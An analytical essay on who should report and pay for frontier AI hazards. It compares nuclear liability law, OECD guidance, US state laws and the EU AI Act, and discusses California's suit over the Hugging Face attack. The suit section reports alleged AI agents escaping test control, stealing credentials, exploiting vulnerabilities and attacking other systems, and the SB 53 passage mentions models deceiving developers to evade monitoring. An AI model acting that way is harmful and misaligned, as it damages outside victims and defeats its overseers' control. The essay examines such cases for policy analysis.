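A law could place the whole duty to disclose on the firm that trains the model, leaving other contributors free to say nothing, or it could give some of them duties too. The first option relies on the training firm to warn the people in danger, as an engineer relies on her employer when she reports a hazard to it. Nuclear liability law has long made one company liable for a danger that many companies helped to create. OECD guidance (2026) instead divides responsibility for AI among nearly everyone involved.

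Nuclear liability law is about who pays after an accident, while a creator's duty is mainly to investigate a hazard and warn people, so the comparison needs some care. The two are easy to confuse because courts often enforce a duty to warn by making whoever neglected it pay. Still, the duty to pay and the duty to investigate and warn can sensibly fall on different companies. One company can compensate everybody who was hurt, since money is worth the same whoever provides it, but it can't tell people what only another company knows.

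### The Vienna Convention and the Price-Anderson Act

Building a nuclear power station takes a reactor designer, steelmakers, suppliers of pumps and valves, builders and lenders. Governments adopted one of the main treaties on paying for nuclear accidents in May 1963, and it came into force in November 1977, according to the official text, the IAEA's *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1996). (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

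Under the treaty, the operator of a nuclear installation is liable for damage from an accident there, and with narrow exceptions nobody else is. Victims don't have to prove that the operator was careless. In exchange, a country may cap what the operator owes, though the cap originally could not be below $5 million per accident. The operator must carry insurance or some other guarantee that it can pay. A company whose faulty valve caused an accident would ordinarily pay nothing, because it isn't liable to victims and the operator can recover money from a supplier only if their written contract expressly allows it. The operator can also recover money from an individual who caused the damage on purpose.

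Victims can easily find out whom to claim from, because the state decides this before any accident. The IAEA's consolidated text of the amended treaty defines the operator as the person the state has designated or recognised as the operator.

The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 protects suppliers by a different method. A court may still find a supplier liable, but the insurance that the operator must buy covers anyone who might be liable for the accident, so the supplier doesn't pay. Lawyers call this economic channelling, and they call the Vienna method legal channelling. If the damage exceeds that insurance, currently $500 million for each site, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps liability at that amount.

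Congress wanted both to compensate the public and to start a nuclear industry. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage that a bad accident might cause, and manufacturers were unwilling to risk their whole companies on the sale of a reactor. The drafters of the Paris Convention, a similar western European treaty of 1960, gave two more reasons. If victims could claim only from the operator, they would avoid a long dispute about which company was at fault. And if every supplier had to insure against the same accident, their overlapping policies would use up scarce insurance.

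Both Paris reasons apply fairly well to frontier AI. A hospital attacked by a model would find it very hard to prove which supplier's contribution made the model dangerous, and insurers can offer only limited cover against a catastrophe. Naming one responsible firm in advance would also have helped with Stable Diffusion, whose makers disagreed afterwards about who developed it.

But nuclear suppliers got their protection in a bargain under which operators accepted liability without fault and had to be able to pay damages. California's SB 53 places neither obligation on training firms. Relieving chip makers and investors of liability without requiring more of training firms would give the industry the protection from that bargain without the obligations.

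The analogy is also weaker for some models than for others. Investigators can usually tell which power station had an accident, but they may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. And once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody operates the model the way a utility operates a reactor.

### What nuclear suppliers must still report

American law protects nuclear suppliers from paying damages but still requires them to report serious defects. Under Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the duty falls on directors and responsible officers of firms that build, own or operate a licensed plant or supply its components. They must immediately notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if they obtain information that reasonably indicates a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. They are excused only if they actually know that the commission has already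 been adequately informed. The passer-by who overheard the remark about Mel's brakes had the same excuse if somebody else had called.

The commission's regulations add a limited duty to investigate. A supplier that finds that a part doesn't meet its specification must normally evaluate the problem within 60 days. A pump maker that can't judge what a flaw would mean inside somebody else's reactor has five working days from realising this to tell its customers, who can then evaluate the flaw themselves. The regulations cover parts meant for safety functions, but they cover an ordinary commercial bolt only once someone has checked it and accepted it for that use.

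This is close to what a contributor to a frontier model could reasonably owe. The supplier must investigate its own product but doesn't have to understand the whole plant, and it must disclose a problem even if it doesn't know how serious the problem is.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows that a manufacturer may know of a hazard that the operator does not. A relief valve stuck open, and the plant's staff, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, but that reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had urged the company to send operators clear instructions 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but no new instructions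 reached them.

A rule about who pays could not have got that warning to Three Mile Island. A duty to report does not guarantee that warnings get through either, since Section 206 already imposed one at the time.

### The OECD's three degrees of involvement

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, covers three overlapping groups of companies. The first supplies inputs, including data, code, capital, cloud services and chips. The second designs, builds, tests, releases or operates AI systems, and the third uses them. Irregular, which tests models, would be in the second group, and Nvidia would be in both the first and the second. The guidance applies to companies, so it gives individual engineers no duties.

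What the OECD expects of a company depends on how the company is involved in a harm.

| Involvement | Meaning | What the OECD expects |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | The company's own conduct produces the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any damage |
| Contributes | The company's conduct produces the harm in combination with others', or leads, helps or encourages another company to cause it. Minor contributions don't count | Stop or prevent its own part, remedy its part of the damage, and press others to reduce the remaining risk |
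| Directly linked | A company it does business with causes the harm, and the harm is connected with its own operations, products or services | Press the other company to prevent or reduce the harm |

The OECD illustrates contribution with a company that designs software to watch workers and flag those who complain about their employer. The company sells the software to a warehouse business known for illegally obstructing unions, and the business uses it to decide whom to dismiss. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use is likely to cause harm, the product lacks safeguards and the buyer has a bad record. But if a university says it needs the software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not substantially helped it do so, since neither the stated use nor the customer gave reason for concern.

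By that reasoning, Nvidia's ordinary chip sales probably only link it to harm done by its customers' models, because training a model is not in itself likely to hurt anyone. However, the OECD warns that a company's involvement can change. In another of its examples, a medical company buys images from a labelling firm whose workers suffer from looking at disturbing pictures. At first the medical company is only linked to their suffering, but it may come to contribute if it keeps buying and does nothing about it. In the same way, a chip maker might come to contribute to harm if it kept supplying a firm after repeated escapes and never asked for any change.

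The three categories don't quite match the difference between a creator's duty and a knower's. A knower doesn't have to look for hazards, whereas the OECD expects every company to look, though a small or distant one may do much less. It expects a supplier that deals with a high-risk developer to ask which risks the developer has found, how it prioritized them, what it is doing about them and whether this is working. A supplier that gets no answer should keep asking and meanwhile consult outside assessments, such as academic studies.

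The OECD also asks all companies, including suppliers and investors, to communicate their policies, the significant risks they have identified, what they have done about those risks and the results. Developers, testers and others in the second group should add information about incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. But the OECD asks only companies that cause or contribute to a serious risk to promptly give the people who may be affected all the information relevant to them.

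In the hospital example, the training firm would therefore have to warn the hospitals. If the cloud host were only linked to the danger, it would press the training firm to act and would describe its own policies in a public report. An annual report would be of little use to a hospital whose network a model could enter this week.

The OECD suggests that investors raise concerns with the companies they own, ask for more information, propose shareholder resolutions and vote against directors. If that fails, they can sell their shares and say publicly that they did so because the company had not carried out due diligence. Outsiders would then know that something was wrong, though not necessarily what. The OECD also notes that early investors are often best placed to exert pressure, which is consistent with Amazon having had more influence over Anthropic in 2023 than somebody who bought its shares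 in November.

The OECD recommends that companies save effort by concentrating on "control points", the few businesses that deal with many others. Its examples include chip makers and foundation models. If a control point does its due diligence properly, its business partners need not check every other company in the chain. This is sensible, but it makes it easy for a company to assume that another company has done the checks.

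The guidance is voluntary. People can complain about a company to a National Contact Point, which is a government office and not a court, in any participating country. Companies can legitimately withhold some information because it is commercially confidential, but the OECD expects them to still try in good faith to communicate. OECD Watch, which campaigned for a stronger text, calls the guidance useful but criticizes it for not identifying the many harms AI can do to people and the environment. That omission probably matters most for a distant supplier, which may have little idea which harms to look for.

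### State laws and Article 25(4)

SB 53 puts its main duties on whoever trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every such developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

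New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds and allows 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also places its duties on developers. None of these laws requires a company to report a hazard merely because it sold the chips, rented out the machines or provided the money.

The state laws therefore single out one firm, as nuclear law does, but they do so for disclosure, where the case for a single firm is weaker. They do not relieve suppliers of liability, so a court could still apply the ordinary rules about components or negligent testing to a chip maker or an investor.

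Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act shares the duty to a small extent. It concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Anyone who supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The help must be enough for the provider to comply with the Act. People who publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

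Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 25(4) should get information from suppliers to the companies that provide those systems, but it does not require suppliers to tell a regulator or the public. It also does little for a training firm that wants information from its own suppliers, because a frontier model is not in itself a high-risk system. The firm will more often be the supplier, explaining its model to a company that makes recruitment software.

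*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why a business that uses AI may not know about risks created further up the supply chain. A supplier may know of a risk and keep it confidential, or may have created one without noticing. The risk may also come from an interaction between several suppliers' technologies and appear only when the finished system is in use.

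A duty to pass on information would deal with the confidential risks, but suppliers can't pass on what they haven't noticed, so they would also need a duty to examine their own products. Neither duty would reveal a risk that arises from a combination of parts. Only someone who has the combination can look for such a risk, and while a frontier model is being made, the training firm is the one that has it. So even a system of shared duties needs one firm to be responsible for examining the whole.

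Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and give the other companies duties based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. They were writing about business users such as banks, which often know much less about a model than the firm that trained it, so their argument against relying on a single company is stronger for a bank than for OpenAI. Microsoft helped fund their research, though their proposals would give companies like it more duties.

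### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working as agents, which pursue a task by themselves. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and allegedly involved about 700 agents.

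The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with "Does 1-100". A Doe is an unnamed party whom the plaintiff may identify later. The state could therefore add a contributor to the suit, but the placeholder is not evidence that it intends to.

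The state claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke unfair competition law by misleading people about its safety. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also alleges attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information and OpenAI's own internal systems. No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models were doing (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*), and the Associated Press notes that the company has published technical and independent reports.

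If the state's account is right, it makes sense to sue only OpenAI. The models, the test environment and the decision to do without safeguards were all OpenAI's. A judge can order OpenAI to monitor its tests properly, but a chip maker or a pension fund could not carry out that order. If the state sued several contributors, each would have an interest in blaming the others, and the court might spend years dividing up the responsibility while the testing went on.

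But the case also shows that it is dangerous to depend on one firm for information. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days afterwards. A duty that fell only on OpenAI could not have produced an earlier warning unless OpenAI had been looking. Hugging Face knew first because it was the victim, so the case is a stronger argument for making it easy for anybody to report an attack than for giving duties to suppliers.

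The allegations about OpenAI's later conduct support shared duties more directly. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control counts its own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK points out. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says its subpoenas produced only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, the state may need other people's records to find out what happened. It can subpoena other companies, but it first has to know which ones to ask. For now, its lawyers have invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

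SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape could also count if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but only in circumstances that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that steal credentials without injuring anyone could fall outside both definitions. If the attack did, giving Microsoft or Nvidia the same duty would not have helped.

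Money plays a fairly small part in the suit. The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both OpenAI entities, they would together owe $400,000, although it could count violations quite differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be worth far more. But a court order changing how OpenAI runs its tests would protect outsiders best.

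### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on the responsibilities of companies that develop frontier AI, which is not legally enforceable. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

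IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which makes the accord a version of the single-firm model, in which each firm answers for the models it makes. Each signatory agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee all this.

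The accord's four commitments concern models, and Nvidia trains models as well as designing chips. It could honour all four without ever asking a customer what it was doing with 50,000 processors, so its signature is less significant than it looks. AMD's absence also matters little, at least for its chips, since the accord would have required almost nothing of it as a supplier.

The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is a more serious gap. Both develop their own models, so they belong on the list even if only developers should have duties. Both are also major hosts, and their records could help show whether another developer's account of its training was true, but the accord would not have made them share those records.

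Companies wrote much of the accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the draft and that Huang helped to shape it and gather support. The accord sets no penalties and no timetable. Zuckerberg described it as a start that the whole industry could agree to. Having companies commit to investigating their own products is a reasonable start. But as IANS describes the four commitments, the auditors report to the directors and the company does not have to publish their findings, so the public would learn that a model had been checked but not whether it had passed.

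### Shared liability among frontier firms

A single firm can be made to pay for a disaster only if it has the money. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier AI firm causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier firms should together pay the rest, which Friedman calls shared residual liability.

Suppose a model does $300 billion of damage and the firm responsible can pay only $180 billion. The other frontier firms would owe the remaining $120 billion, in proportion to how risky each is. If there were three of them, and a formula rated their riskiness at 3, 2 and 1, they would pay $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion.

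Friedman thinks firms spend too little on safety partly because they will never have to pay for the worst disasters. If a $300 billion claim could bankrupt a firm, it has no financial reason to worry about a $3 trillion one. Firms also fear that rivals will overtake them if they slow down, and regulators can't keep up with the technology. Under his scheme, each firm would have a stake in its rivals' safety. It might watch them more closely, share ways to make models safer, or set up a joint insurance fund, as some large American law firms have done.

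Friedman's model is the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. American reactor operators have had a similar arrangement since 1975, when Congress required them all to contribute to the cost of an accident at any one plant. So making one company responsible for a hazard doesn't rule out sharing the cost, even in nuclear law. The Price-Anderson Act spreads the cost among companies that run the same kind of hazard and spares their suppliers. Friedman would likewise charge frontier firms, but not chip makers or investors unless they were also frontier firms.

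His formula might not reward care. He suggests estimating a firm's riskiness partly from its computing power and AI revenue, which both measure size, so a large firm that tested thoroughly could owe more than a small one that hardly tested. Adding a measure of how well each firm tests would help, but someone outside the firms would have to do the measuring.

The scheme would also help less with disclosure than with payment. A firm that might have to pay for a rival's mistakes has good reason to ask what the rival's tests found, and more expertise than most regulators to interpret the results. But the rival would be sharing those results with a competitor rather than the public. After an accident, every firm in the scheme would save money if the victims claimed less, so none would have much reason to publicise evidence that the damage was worse than people thought. Competition authorities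 may also object to arrangements between rivals, and the OECD warns that these authorities tend to be more sceptical of completely private ones. Both problems would be smaller if firms had to give a regulator whatever they told one another about hazards.

### Who should pay and who should report

The best argument for putting the whole duty on the training firm is that people do less when they think others share the job. The AI workers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed already tended to see preventing harm as somebody else's responsibility. If a cloud host, a data vendor and a testing contractor all had a duty to warn the public, each might wait for another to go first.

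Sharing the duty could produce too many warnings. Suppose a hospital hears about the same model from the firm that trained it, the firm that hosts it and two data vendors, all using different words. Its staff might lose a day working out whether they had four problems or one, and they might read the next warnings less carefully. Suppliers would also have to pay people to study models that the training firm was already studying.

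These are good reasons for having one firm examine the whole model and issue the main warning, but not for letting everyone else keep quiet. A contributor can report what it knows to the training firm and a regulator without writing to every hospital. The regulator can compare the reports, ensure that the hospitals get one clear warning, and issue it itself if the firm doesn't. As under section 206, someone who knows that the regulator already has the information needn't report it again.

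Contributors' reports also needn't duplicate one another if each contributor reports only what it can see. The host would report unexpected outgoing traffic from a test network, and the contractor would report a fault in its own test environment. Neither would have to say whether the model was safe. A contributor's duty to examine its own work would have roughly the same limits.

The value of sharing the duty to report depends on whether a regulator can use the reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs engineers who understand reactors, and it can shut one down. The California office that collects AI incident reports has no clear power to make a company change anything. Until some authority has that power, sharing the duty may do little more than make the records more complete.

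The nuclear approach seems better, however, for deciding who should pay for harm. Relieving suppliers of liability would also make them more willing to look for hazards, which Dow Chemical's case discourages. If the training firm paid for harm regardless of what its suppliers had done, a supplier could run a test without creating evidence for people who might sue it.

A fair objection to such protection is that a supplier that never pays may become careless. Irregular's open connection shows that a contractor's carelessness can hurt outsiders. The nuclear treaties allow a partial answer, because an operator can recover its costs from a supplier if their contract says so. Under a similar rule, a breached organisation could claim from the developer without working out which company had misconfigured the test, and the developer could then claim from Irregular. If a small contractor could not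 pay much, the developer would bear the loss instead of the victim.

A supplier should also lose its protection if it hides a danger. Otherwise it might expect no penalty for staying silent. A fine for failing to report would usually be better than a share of the damages, because the state could impose it before anyone was hurt and wouldn't have to prove how much harm the silence had caused.

Making one firm pay works badly if the firm goes bankrupt, as the asbestos companies in *DeVries* did. A law that protected AI suppliers from claims would therefore have to make training firms carry insurance and set up a scheme like Friedman's for damage the insurance doesn't cover. If lawmakers won't require either, they should leave suppliers open to claims, even though that gives suppliers a reason to avoid learning about the risks.

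In the hospital example, such a law would have required the cloud host to ask about the unexplained traffic and send its logs to the training firm and the regulator. The testers who blamed a faulty configuration would then have had to explain why their sealed network was connecting to outside computers. If the model had broken into hospitals anyway, the hospitals would have claimed compensation from the training firm, and nobody would have had to decide what share of the damage the host had caused.
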